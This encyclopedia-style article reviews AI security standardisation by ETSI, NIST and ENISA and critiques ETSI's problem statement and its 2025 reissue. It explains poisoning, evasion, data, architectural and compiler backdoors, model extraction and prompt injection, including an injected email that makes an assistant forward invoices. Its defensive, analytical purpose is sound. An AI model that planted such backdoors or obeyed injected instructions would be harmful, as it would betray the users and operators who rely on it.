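# Standards for the security of AI systems: problem statements, threat taxonomies and preliminary reports

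## Background: machine-learning systems, the ways they are attacked, and who writes standards for them

Standards for the security of artificial intelligence (AI) set out how the people who build, sell and run AI systems should protect those systems from attack. Before a standards body can write requirements, its members have to agree on what they want to protect, which attacks they count as threats and what their terms mean. They record that agreement in preliminary documents: problem statements, threat taxonomies and technical reports. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) set up a group for this work in 2019, and other bodies in Europe and the United States have published their own classifications and guides.

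Most of this work concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) first defines AI much more broadly, as roughly the ability of a system to do tasks that people would call intelligent if a human did them. It then narrows its scope to machine learning because that is where usable systems had appeared.

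### How a machine-learning system is made

ETSI divides the life cycle of a machine-learning system into eight stages: data acquisition, data curation, model design, software build, training, testing, deployment and updates. To build a spam filter, for example, developers gather a large number of emails, clean them up and mark each one as spam or legitimate. They choose a mathematical form for the model and write the software around it. In training, the software repeatedly runs the model on the marked emails and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its answers match the marks well enough. The developers then test the model on emails they held back from training. After deployment, the filter sorts new emails (engineers call this inference), and the developers update it as spam changes.

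In symbols, a model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, and $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. Given $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, training searches for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where the loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the label. The code fixes the form of $f$ and the method of search. The values in $\hat\theta$ depend on the examples, and those values decide which emails the filter blocks. So a person who changes enough of the examples can change what the filter does without touching a line of code, and a reviewer who reads every line will not find the change. ETSI (2019), in the letter that announced its new group to other standards bodies, put it briefly: "(training) data forms the behaviour of subsymbolic AI". Subsymbolic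 AI is AI that works through numerical parameters instead of rules that a person wrote down.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, follow the same scheme on a far larger scale. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of answers and preferences supplied by people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that collecting the data, training the model and building applications are often done by different organisations. A firm that sells a customer-service assistant may therefore never have seen the data used to train its model.

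### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and ETSI describes securing AI as preserving all three throughout the life cycle.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on patients' records. If an outsider can work out from the model's answers whose records the hospital used, confidentiality has failed, even if nobody broke into the hospital's database.

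Integrity is the assurance that information and the methods of processing it are accurate and complete. It fails, for example, when a few stickers on a stop sign cause a car's vision model to classify the sign as a speed-limit sign.

Availability means that authorised users can reach the system and use it on demand. A machine-learning system can lose availability even while all its servers are running. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed this for a spam filter. Nelson's group added "spam" made of long runs of words from ordinary mail to the training set, and the resulting filter blocked more legitimate messages. If the filter blocks too many, its owner has to switch it off.

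The example also shows that integrity and availability are closely related in machine learning. A model has lost its integrity if it gives wrong answers on a few inputs chosen by the attacker, and its availability if it gives wrong answers on so many inputs that it is useless. The difference is one of degree, so two analysts can classify the same attack differently. Terms vary too. Vassilev and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, classify attacks on confidentiality under "privacy".

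### The families of attack

In *poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the training data, the learning procedure or the model itself so that the trained system misbehaves. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that updated itself from its conversations. Within hours users had steered it into posting highly offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in about a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to shift Google's Gmail filter so that later malicious mail would pass. Both systems kept training on whatever strangers sent them. Poisoning is harder when developers train once on a fixed dataset, but it is still possible. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. In federated learning, where many participants each train on their own data and a server combines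 the results, one dishonest participant can submit a corrupted contribution.

The Tay chatbot case is hard to classify. Vassilev and colleagues call it the first real-world poisoning attack. ETSI describes what is plainly the same case, without naming the chatbot, as an example of bias that enters a system after deployment, and adds that bias is not necessarily a security issue.

*Evasion* leaves the model alone. The attacker alters an input to the deployed model so that the output is wrong, as Kevin Eykholt and colleagues did with black and white stickers on road signs. Researchers usually state the problem as an optimisation. For an input $x$ and a wrong class $t$ that the attacker wants, find the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it:

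$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x+\delta) = t$$

Optimisation can find a change to an image so small that a person sees no difference. Real attackers seem to use simpler methods. A study that Vassilev and colleagues cite examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector was uncertain about. It identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

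A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker plants before deployment and that a particular input later triggers. In the BadNets experiment of 2017, Tianyu Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Ordinary testing is poor at detecting such a backdoor because ordinary test images don't carry the patch. ETSI stresses that a backdoor attack requires action both in training and in use, whereas poisoning requires action only in training and evasion only in use. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but a model can also inherit one from the pre-trained model its developers built on.

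*Model extraction* is copying by asking. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated it in 2016 against several commercial prediction services, using nothing but queries and answers. For a simple model the algebra is short. Logistic regression on $d$ input features returns a probability $p$ that satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

Each query therefore yields one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and constant $b$, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. Large neural networks are harder to recover exactly, so the attacker normally settles for a model that performs about as well as the original. Often the attacker wants the copy only to study it at length and design evasion attacks against the original.

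*Model inversion* works backwards from a model's output to an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it recovers a representative of a class, which is similar to the training images but not an exact copy of one. This can be harmful in face recognition, where each class is a single person and a representative of the class is a picture of that person's face. Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces this way in 2015.

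In *membership inference* the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Training pushes down the loss on the training examples, so a low loss is a clue. In the simplest version, by Samuel Yeom and colleagues, the attacker computes the loss and answers "yes" whenever

$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) < \tau$$

with $\tau$ set at the average loss on the training examples. If the training set was a study of patients with a rare disease, a correct "yes" discloses a diagnosis.

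*Prompt injection* is specific to language models. It consists of text that the model treats as an instruction although its operator did not intend it as one. The user may type this text directly, or it may arrive in a web page, a document or other third-party content, which is called indirect injection. For example, if an assistant has access to a mailbox, someone could send an email containing the sentence "forward all invoices to this address", and the assistant could forward the invoices when the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail. This can happen because language models are designed to receive the operator's instructions and outside data in a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command. ETSI's December 2020 list of attack types, which predates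 ChatGPT by almost two years, does not include prompt injection.

### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack can depend on how much the attacker knows, and ETSI distinguishes three levels of knowledge. At every level, the attacker knows the system's inputs and outputs. A full knowledge attacker also knows its internal design and operation, a partial knowledge attacker has only a limited understanding of them, and a zero knowledge attacker knows nothing about them. NIST calls roughly the same levels white-box, gray-box and black-box. The term "zero knowledge" can mislead, because the attacker can still send queries and study the answers, and because cryptographers use the term for something unrelated.

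Keeping a model's workings secret protects it less than these labels suggest. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, design an attack with full knowledge of that model, and then use the attack on the real target. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Researchers therefore analyse the white-box case even where no real attacker is likely to have such access, to see how the system holds up against the worst-case adversary.

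### The bodies that publish standards and guidance

Standards and guidance are both usually voluntary. A standard differs in that a recognised body approves it under fixed rules, and a law or contract can then refer to it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024) is a draft catalogue of dozens of organisations relevant to AI security, a handful of which matter most for definitions and threats.

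| Body | What it is | What it publishes on AI or its security |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI | European standards body for information and communications technology | Standards, and reports that prepare the ground for them |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Joint AI committee of the two other standards bodies that EU law recognises | European standards, many of them adapted from ISO/IEC texts |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | AI subcommittee of the two main international standards organisations | International standards on AI terms, data and trustworthiness |
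| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 | Security subcommittee of the same two organisations | International standards on information security and privacy |
| ITU-T SG17 | Security study group of the UN's telecommunications agency | International standards, under the name "Recommendations" |
| NIST | US government agency for measurement and standards | Guidance, including a risk framework and a taxonomy of attacks |
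| ENISA | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Guidance and reports; it also works on certification schemes |
| MITRE | US non-profit research organisation | Guidance: ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems |
| OWASP | Open community of software-security specialists | Guidance: the AI Exchange, a shared guide to threats and controls |

JTC 21 has the closest tie to legislation. Its remit, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité reproduces, is to "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy creates no legal standard or requirement. ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) is a report about standards, not a standard itself, though its title may suggest otherwise.

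### How ETSI's group began

ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) first met on 23 October 2019. An Industry Specification Group is a light structure that ETSI can set up quickly. It admits non-members on certain conditions, chooses its own work and approves its own documents, according to ETSI's *Standards development and committees*.

ETSI announced three aims for the group: to secure AI from attack; to mitigate attacks that use AI, such as synthetic speech that fools a voice-based login; and to use AI to improve conventional security measures. Poisoning, evasion and the other families of attack all fall under the first aim, but the aims overlap in practice. A malware detector built on machine learning is both a defensive tool and a target, and researchers have found a universal evasion attack, one alteration that works across many inputs, against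 a commercial detector from Cylance.

At that meeting, the members agreed to work on a threat ontology, a report on the supply of training data and guidelines for security testing. ETSI wrote that they needed the ontology because there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI". The problem statement was still under discussion.

Four years later, a full technical committee replaced the group. The group's second term was due to end in the last quarter of 2023, and ETSI (2023) announced on 17 October that the group had suggested closing and transferring its activity. The reason was that ETSI's rules bar an Industry Specification Group from work covered by a European Commission standardisation request, while a technical committee can contribute to such requests directly. ETSI had in mind the coming AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, and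 NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security.

According to ETSI (2023), the new committee, TC SAI, first met on 4 December 2023, elected Scott Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items, some inherited and some new. It has since produced a European Standard, EN 304 223. Forming the committee made ETSI eligible for a request under the AI Act, but Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, told a workshop on 8 May 2025 that ETSI had not been invited to address such a request.

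## How a problem statement defines the security problem

ETSI's group finished its 24-page problem statement, GR SAI 004, before any of its other documents, and it came out in December 2020. A problem statement sets out what people need to protect, against what, and at which stage of a system's life, but leaves the choice of measures to later documents. Alex Leadbeater, then the group's chair, described the aim in Electronic Specifier's *Report paves the way for first world standards in securing AI* as "a comprehensive definition of the challenges faced when securing AI".

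### From "intelligent" tasks to supervised learning

ETSI broadly defines artificial intelligence as a system's ability to handle representations, "both explicit and implicit", and procedures in order to do tasks that would require intelligence in a human. An explicit representation is presumably something like a written rule, and an implicit one something like the parameters of a trained model. ETSI also considered a classification from the Association for Computing Machinery, which divides AI into eleven categories with many subcategories, but found it too complex to serve as a definition.

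ETSI's own definition of AI sets almost no limits. A route planner, a 1980s chess program and a tax calculator all do things that take intelligence when a person does them, so a manufacturer couldn't use the definition to decide whether a product falls under a standard. ETSI narrows the scope mainly in the next step, by restricting it to machine learning, and names four kinds. In supervised learning all the training data carry labels, in semi-supervised learning only some do, and in unsupervised learning none do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act in an environment. An expert system built from hand-written rules is therefore AI by the definition, but the only thing in the rest of the document that applies to it is a reminder that ordinary software flaws still matter.

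Even within machine learning, the problem statement fits some methods better than others. It describes training as running the model repeatedly on data "for which the desired output is known", which is supervised learning. In reinforcement learning there may be no fixed data set, and an attacker could target the reward or the training environment. The problem statement lists reinforcement learning but discusses no such attacks.

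### Eight stages and three properties

ETSI's problem statement reduces the security problem to confidentiality, integrity and availability at each of eight stages, which gives 24 combinations. It identifies a problem specific to machine learning in eleven of them.

| Stage | What is at risk | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Integrity | An attacker plants bad data, or careless collection degrades the data |
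| Data curation | Integrity | Labels are wrong, or conversion and augmentation distort the data |
| Model design | Generic issues only | None specific to machine learning |
| Software build | Generic issues only | None specific to machine learning |
| Training | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | The model leaks its training data; an attacker plants a backdoor or alters the learning algorithm; poisoning ruins the results |
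| Testing | Availability | Some inputs make the model fail, so users don't get the service they need |
| Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Outsiders infer training data; altered inputs or triggers produce wrong outputs; malfunctions put the system out of use |
| Upgrades | Integrity, availability | An update sets off a dormant backdoor or brings in poisoned parameters |

A combination can be empty even though something can go wrong there, because the problem statement deliberately excludes problems that all hardware and software share. For example, if a thief copies a hospital's patient records before training begins, confidentiality has failed at the data acquisition stage. But the same theft could happen at a hospital that doesn't use machine learning, so the row for that stage lists only integrity.

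ETSI considers training the most critical stage because it establishes how the system behaves. The least obvious problem it lists for training is the confidentiality one, which comes from work by Congzheng Song and colleagues. An attacker gets made-up inputs into the training set, with labels that encode pieces of the real data. The model learns these examples along with its proper task. Once the model is in use, the attacker submits the made-up inputs and decodes the data from the answers. An attacker with some knowledge of the parameters can also hide data in bits that the model doesn't need.

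The problem statement includes an attack called "denial of features" under availability. Some methods for grouping unlabelled data weight each feature by how informative it is. An attacker who knows the weights can reverse them, so that the most informative features count least.

The table classifies similar errors inconsistently. Suppose a sticker makes a car's vision model misread a stop sign. If a tester finds this before release, ETSI treats it as an availability failure, reasoning that a function that doesn't meet its specification isn't available to the user. If a vandal puts the same sticker on a sign once the car is on the road, the same error counts as a loss of integrity. Yet the table lists poisoning that leads to wrong answers under availability.

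ENISA's classification is easier to apply. It puts evasion and poisoning under integrity, because they make the output wrong, and keeps availability for denial of service. One of its examples is the "sponge" input, which an attacker designs to make the model take as long as possible to compute an answer. The inconsistency in ETSI's table matters little to an engineer who uses it as a checklist. It would matter more in a standard with separate requirements for integrity and availability, because a supplier could dispute which requirement a failure breaches.

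### One phase or two

ETSI distinguishes attacks mostly by the number of phases in which an attacker has to act: two for a backdoor and one for poisoning or evasion. This is useful to a defender, who gets two chances to stop a backdoor, but it is hard to say which phase is which.

The ETSI problem statement describes three kinds of poisoning. In data set poisoning, an attacker introduces incorrect or wrongly labelled examples. In algorithm poisoning, the attacker interferes with the learning process, for example as a dishonest participant in federated learning. In model poisoning, the attacker replaces the whole deployed model with another. According to the rule, poisoning requires action only in the training phase, but only algorithm poisoning plainly happens then. The problem statement places data set poisoning in collection and curation, which come before training, and a deployed model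 can be replaced only after training. ETSI also concedes that model poisoning is much like a traditional cyber-attack in which someone swaps files, so under the document's rule about generic problems it hardly belongs on the list.

The distinction still holds if it is based instead on whether the attacker must alter the input while the system is in use. Poisoning does not require this, because the model is already damaged and ordinary inputs trigger the effects. Evasion consists entirely of altering the input. A backdoor requires both an altered input and earlier interference with the data, the parameters or the files of a deployed model.

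Systems that keep learning while in use are harder to fit into ETSI's lifecycle. The cycle has a stage for upgrades, which suits a product that receives a new version every few months much better than a system that changes with every conversation. Users of the Tay chatbot, for example, supplied training data after its release. ENISA warns that such systems are easy to poison because checking data quality in real time is very difficult. A high-risk system of this kind would need continuous data validation and risk assessment, which ENISA considers feasible in concept but still a subject of research. ENISA adds that nobody has settled how often a system must retrain to count as "continuous learning".

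### Can an attacker hide something in the design?

ETSI sees "no security challenges which are specific to machine learning systems" in model design and software build. It gives no argument for this, but one is easy to supply. A model's behaviour comes from its training data. Design produces diagrams and equations and build produces code, all of which engineers have known how to review for decades. If the design fixes only the general form of a model, it should not be possible to hide a particular behaviour in it.

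Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, showed that there is. Most backdoors sit in the parameters $\theta$ of a model $f_\theta$, so a user who throws the parameters away and trains afresh on clean data gets rid of them. An architectural backdoor sits in the form of $f$, which the design fixes. In outline, the model becomes

$$f_\theta(x) = h_\theta\big(g_\theta(x) + m(x)\big)$$

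where $g$ and $h$ are the ordinary early and late layers and $m$ is a component that the attacker has added. On ordinary inputs $m(x)$ is zero or close to it, and the model trains and performs much as usual. When the trigger is present, $m(x)$ is large and swamps the work of the early layers. Since $m$ has no parameters, training can't change it.

To test this, the researchers built image classifiers with three kinds of backdoor. They then reset all the parameters and retrained on a different data set, photographs of twelve celebrities, as a careful user would. Two of the backdoors had been in the parameters, one inserted through poisoned data and the other by hand, and neither worked after retraining. The third was in the architecture, and it still worked. When the trigger was in the picture, the model labelled every face as Will Smith, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

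Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe the attack's limits. It needs a direct path from input to output with no trainable parameters, because otherwise training can learn to compensate. In the form they tested, the attacker could make the model wrong but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave. An automated search for backdoored designs produced weak results, nearly all of which disappeared within a few rounds of further training. They also argue that simple checks, such as rejecting any design with such a path, can protect users in practice.

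That seems to weaken ETSI's verdict. A check for paths without trainable parameters makes no sense for a payroll program, and ordinary code reviewers won't have it on their lists. A problem that needs its own defence is specific to machine learning in the sense that matters to someone writing requirements.

Later work suggests that the defence is harder. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey for the Alan Turing Institute, describes designs that spread the hidden logic over several layers so that no single component looks suspicious. It cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted component. In the same study, an architectural backdoor kept a success rate of 96.2% after complete retraining, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary backdoor. Architectural backdoors can also compromise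 confidentiality as well as integrity. Services often process several users' requests in one batch, and the survey describes backdoors that let one user read or alter another user's output.

The 2020 document is also internally inconsistent. ETSI lists cost functions (the loss that training minimises) and optimisation algorithms among the products of model design, and treats them as harmless there. Two rows later, under training, ETSI warns that an attacker can modify the learning algorithm so that the model fails on certain samples but still passes the client's tests. Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov have demonstrated such an attack, planting a backdoor through a malicious loss function without any knowledge of the training data.

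The case against the "software build" row is weaker. A compiler translates a program, or a trained model, into instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used a malicious compiler to insert a backdoor during that translation. Inspecting the data or the training process can't reveal it, because the backdoor doesn't exist at those stages. In their tests, the backdoor always worked when triggered and never changed the output on clean inputs. The trigger was also too improbable to occur by accident. The text version, for example, appears nowhere in Wikipedia. The researchers conclude that a user needs provenance, a record of origin and handling, for the whole pipeline, including the architecture, compiler and hardware specification.

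ETSI's entry for the build stage, "generic issues only", is defensible because the threat is old. Clifford and colleagues open with Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can put a backdoor into an ordinary program. The risk is that a team that has screened its data and trained model for backdoors may believe it has finished, although a compiler can still add one afterwards.

It is not known whether anyone has used such attacks outside a laboratory. Childress and colleagues report that a scanner run by the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million versions of publicly shared models and raised about 352,000 findings, apparently counting suspicious features of all kinds. Some of the flagged files contain structures that look like architectural backdoors. No public analysis has shown that any of them can be triggered, and their survey treats them as suspicious rather than as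 confirmed attacks. The 2020 text predates most of this research. The January 2025 revision came after the 2022 papers but kept the verdict on both stages word for word.

### Where security ends

About four of the document's pages deal with bias, ethics and explainability, which ETSI calls design challenges. ETSI first says they can be seen either as security challenges or as features that malicious actors can exploit, but then places each largely outside security. It says that bias is not necessarily a security issue, and that ethical concerns have no direct bearing on confidentiality, integrity or availability, although they affect whether people trust a system. It describes explainability, the degree to which people can understand how a system reached a decision, as "more related to assurance and trust than to security".

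ETSI's definitions don't support this distinction. They define integrity as accuracy and completeness, which doesn't require an attacker. Survey data, for example, are incomplete because they cover only people willing to answer surveys, so a model trained on them has an integrity problem by this definition. The problem statement also treats such flaws as integrity problems when it lists careless data collection among the integrity challenges and calls for unbiased data sets at the curation stage. But a few pages later, it states that bias may simply mean the system doesn't do its job.

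ENISA handles the question more openly by setting out two readings of AI cybersecurity. The narrow one is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components and their associated data and processes. The broad one adds features of trustworthiness: data quality, oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability. Because the narrow reading covers only attacks, it separates deliberate problems from accidental ones, which ETSI's definitions do not. For example, it covers a biased survey only if somebody skewed it on purpose.

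The narrow reading lets security specialists use tools they already have. ENISA argues that AI is in essence software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management can reduce many of the risks if someone explains how to apply them. For instance, existing quality standards cover data manipulation but don't mention data poisoning, which is one form of it. But ENISA also notes that compliance with those two standards is a property of an organisation rather than a particular system, and that the opacity of some models hinders ordinary quality assurance.

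A narrow definition also keeps conflicts between goals visible. ENISA mentions a possible trade-off between transparency and cybersecurity. For example, a bank that explains every refused loan in detail treats its customers well, but the explanations may also help someone copy or deceive the model. If "security" covers both goals, the bank can't tell from a requirement for more security whether to explain more or less.

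The argument for the broad reading starts from the fact that machine-learning systems make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. To recognise an attack, an operator first has to know what normal failure looks like. ENISA gives the example of two common measures, which for a spam filter are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of spam messages the filter blocks, $FP$ the number of legitimate messages it blocks, and $FN$ the number of spam messages it lets through. If the filter's precision is normally 98% and drops to 85% overnight, someone may have poisoned it. ENISA notes that such a check works better against large-scale attacks than against specific ones, and a backdoor that only one sender knows how to trigger would hardly move either number. Still, accuracy measurement is a trustworthiness feature by ENISA's list,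 and here it serves as an alarm. Human oversight can do the same job, and so can records of where data came from.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have one joint committee, JTC 13, for cybersecurity in the narrow sense and another, JTC 21, for the wider set of AI topics. If both write standards for robustness, a manufacturer could face conflicting standards, so ENISA recommends a unified approach.

ENISA adopts the narrow reading and adds considerations from the broad one. This is probably the best arrangement available, provided that the narrow reading determines what counts as a security failure and the features in the broad one count among the means of preventing or noticing it. Explainability then has a role in security, contrary to ETSI's sentence about assurance and trust. For example, Bober-Irizar and colleagues examined their own backdoored models with an explanation method that estimates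 how much each pixel contributes to an answer.

### The "real-world" attacks

A problem statement should also indicate which attacks people actually carry out. Early in the 2020 document, ETSI says that theoretical attacks are plentiful and that practical attacks with enough motivation and impact are "less common". It nevertheless introduces the six cases in the last chapter as real-world attacks observed on AI systems.

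| Case | What the drafters describe | Is it an attack on an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-blocking | Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated nine classes of attack, and misleading examples for eight ad classifiers | Yes, by researchers |
| Malware | Stuart Millar and colleagues built a detector that withstood four disguising techniques | Criminals do use the techniques, but the study is about a defence |
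| Deepfakes | People have used synthetic images and video for hoaxes and financial fraud | No, mostly deception of people |
| Handwriting | A university team imitated a person's handwriting | No, though a forger could misuse it |
| Human voice | Researchers generated realistic audio | No, though an impostor could misuse it |
| Fake conversation | A start-up released a chatbot that talked like television characters | No, a commercial product |

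ENISA distinguishes the cybersecurity of AI from the malicious use of AI. The last four cases belong to malicious use, if they involve misuse at all. The two categories can overlap, since a synthetic voice that defeats a voice-based login may well be one machine-learning system deceiving another, but the problem statement mentions this only as a possibility. None of the six cases is a documented attack by a real adversary on a particular deployed AI system, with an account of what the attacker did and how it harmed the victim.

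Better cases existed by 2020, including the spammers' campaign against Gmail's filter and the manipulation of the Tay chatbot, which the problem statement discusses only under bias. The cautious remark at the beginning therefore describes the situation in 2020 better than the chapter title at the end. ETSI attributes the scarcity to a lack of motivation or reward for attackers, which is plausible, but six cases of this kind could not establish it.

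### The 2025 reissue

In January 2025 ETSI replaced the document with a technical report, TR 104 221, under the same title. The report has the same structure and most of the same sentences, with few differences in substance.

| Clause | Change from 2020 |
|---|---|
| 4.1 History | Practical attacks are no longer "less common" but increasingly in evidence, especially those using generative AI and deepfakes |
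| 4.2 Definition of AI | Same definition; the EU AI Act's definition of an "AI system" now stands beside it |
| 4.3.1 Life cycle | A ninth stage, "Results", between deployment and updates; the table still has eight rows |
| 4.3.4 and 4.3.5 Design and build | None |
| 4.3.7 Testing | A paragraph on the AI Act's testing duty for high-risk systems |
| 4.3.8 Deployment | A remark on specialised AI chips, and on the temptation to use AI where it doesn't suit the task |
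| 5.2 Bias | Many problems of bias are now "wider societal security issues" |
| 5.3 Ethics | None |
| 5.4 Explainability | A note on the related word "explicability"; the sentence on assurance and trust stays |
| 6 and 7 Attack types and misuse | None |
| 8 Real-world cases | None; the same six |

Some of the additions don't fit well with the earlier text. The "Results" stage has no description and no entry in the table, so a reader can't tell whether results raise problems of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The new sentence on practical attacks cites an ENISA forecast, but the last chapter still describes many attacks as "of academic interest only".

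ETSI is similarly hasty in a note on the AI Act's definition. The Act describes a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. ETSI considers its own definition consistent with this, on the understanding that the tasks in its definition can influence such environments. That addresses influence on environments but not autonomy or inference. A tax calculator that applies fixed rules could meet ETSI's definition, yet it probably does not infer anything in the Act's sense.

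On bias, the revision moves closer to the broad reading. It calls for standards work to capture societal issues while making cybersecurity measures as effective as possible, but it doesn't explain how. The change added nothing to the table of stages.

The document mentions generative AI once, in the new sentence on practical attacks, as a tool for attackers rather than something to protect. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years by then, but the attack types are the same as in 2020: poisoning, input attacks, backdoors and reverse engineering. A developer who connects a language model to a company mailbox will find no mention of language models or prompt injection in ETSI's text.

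## Why reports come before standards

ETSI's members first met to work on the security of AI in October 2019, and ETSI published baseline requirements for AI systems in April 2025. In between, they wrote mainly reports, including both versions of the problem statement. Reports contain no requirements that a supplier could violate. The usual justification for writing them first is that people have to agree on a problem before they can write rules about it. The strength of this justification depends partly on how hard it is to get ETSI to approve each kind of document.

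### Six kinds of document

ETSI's *Understanding standards* defines each type of document by its content and by who approves it. The procedure is in ETSI's rulebook, the Directives, which it reissued on 1 September 2026 (ETSI, 2026). The last column of the table shows the total number of days the rules allow between approval by the drafters and publication, if every step takes the full time allowed and nobody outside the drafting group raises a technical objection.

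| Document | Content | Who approves it | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group report (GR) | Informative text only | The Industry Specification Group that wrote it | 44 |
| Group specification (GS) | Requirements, explanation or both | The Industry Specification Group that wrote it | 44 |
| Technical report (TR) | Explanation | The technical committee that wrote it | 44 |
| Technical specification (TS) | Requirements that people need quickly | The technical committee that wrote it | 44 |
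| ETSI Standard (ES) | Requirements | All full and associate members, in a vote | 114 |
| European Standard (EN) | A text for specifically European needs, or one that the Commission has requested | National standards organisations, in a weighted vote | 138 |

A European Standard takes longest because people who took no part in writing it have to accept it. National standards organisations have 84 days to consult in their own countries, send comments and vote, and they have to give reasons for a "no". If anyone sends a technical comment, ETSI ignores the result of the vote, and the drafters have to discuss the comment at a meeting. If they decide minor changes are enough, they can ask for a second, 28-day vote. The whole process can then take about 240 days, plus the time needed for redrafting. If the changes are substantial, the drafters have to start the procedure again or drop the project.

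Reports have no legal consequences of their own, whereas a buyer can write a specification into a contract and hold the supplier to it. When a European Standard is published, the national organisation in each participating country also has three months to announce it and six more to adopt it as a national standard. It normally has to withdraw any conflicting national standard by the same deadline.

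If ETSI wrote the standard at the Commission's request, the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. It becomes a harmonised standard only when it is cited. If a manufacturer then follows it, the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission checks the text before citing it, and the presumption may apply to only part of the standard.

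A document's status is easy to misread. One online catalogue lists the current stage of ETSI's 2025 problem statement as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)", where OJ is the Official Journal. Software appears to have generated the entry, because under the Directives a technical report cannot become a harmonised standard.

ISO and IEC also use the names "technical report" and "technical specification", but under different rules. Their technical report is also purely informative. Their technical specification is provisional. A committee publishes one when a subject is still developing, or when it can't yet get agreement on a full international standard, and has to review it within three years. A report needs a simple majority of the committee's voting national members and a specification needs two thirds, whereas an ETSI committee approves both under the same procedure.

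### What the wording shows

In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Drafters can't use "must" except when they quote someone else. Each document has a list near the front of the verbs with these fixed meanings. ETSI left "shall" and "shall not" out of the list in its 2020 problem statement, so the drafters could make recommendations but not set requirements.

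The problem statement has no normative references, which are documents that the reader needs in order to apply the text. All 31 works it cites are informative, meaning that they are helpful but not required. According to a disclaimer on its cover, the report "represents the views of those members who participated" in the group and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. The cover of the 2025 version, which a technical committee approved, has no such disclaimer.

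ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (TS 104 050, 2025) shows what changes when a report becomes a specification. Its list of modal verbs now includes "shall". It has two normative references: ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms, and ETSI's own method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks.

The body of this 28-page specification uses "shall" to express a requirement only twice. One sentence requires readers to consider AI for each element of ETSI's description of an attack. The other requires them to model an AI agent, when it acts as an adversary, as a special case of a threat agent. Both concern how an analyst describes threats, so a company that sells a chatbot could hardly violate either. A tester would also struggle to establish whether someone had "considered" AI.

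ETSI also had trouble keeping informative and normative material apart. The specification lists the revised problem statement and a report on mitigation strategies as informative references, which, by the standard wording of that clause, are not needed to apply the specification. But its opening clause calls the same two reports "essential for understanding the scope". The specification also adopts the problem statement's terms, including its broad definition of AI, which first appeared in a non-binding report.

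### The argument for starting with reports

The argument for writing reports before standards is that people do not agree on what an attack on AI is, nobody can test a requirement whose terms are undefined, and informative texts are quicker to agree on and revise than requirements. A standards body should therefore settle the problem and the vocabulary in reports before it writes requirements.

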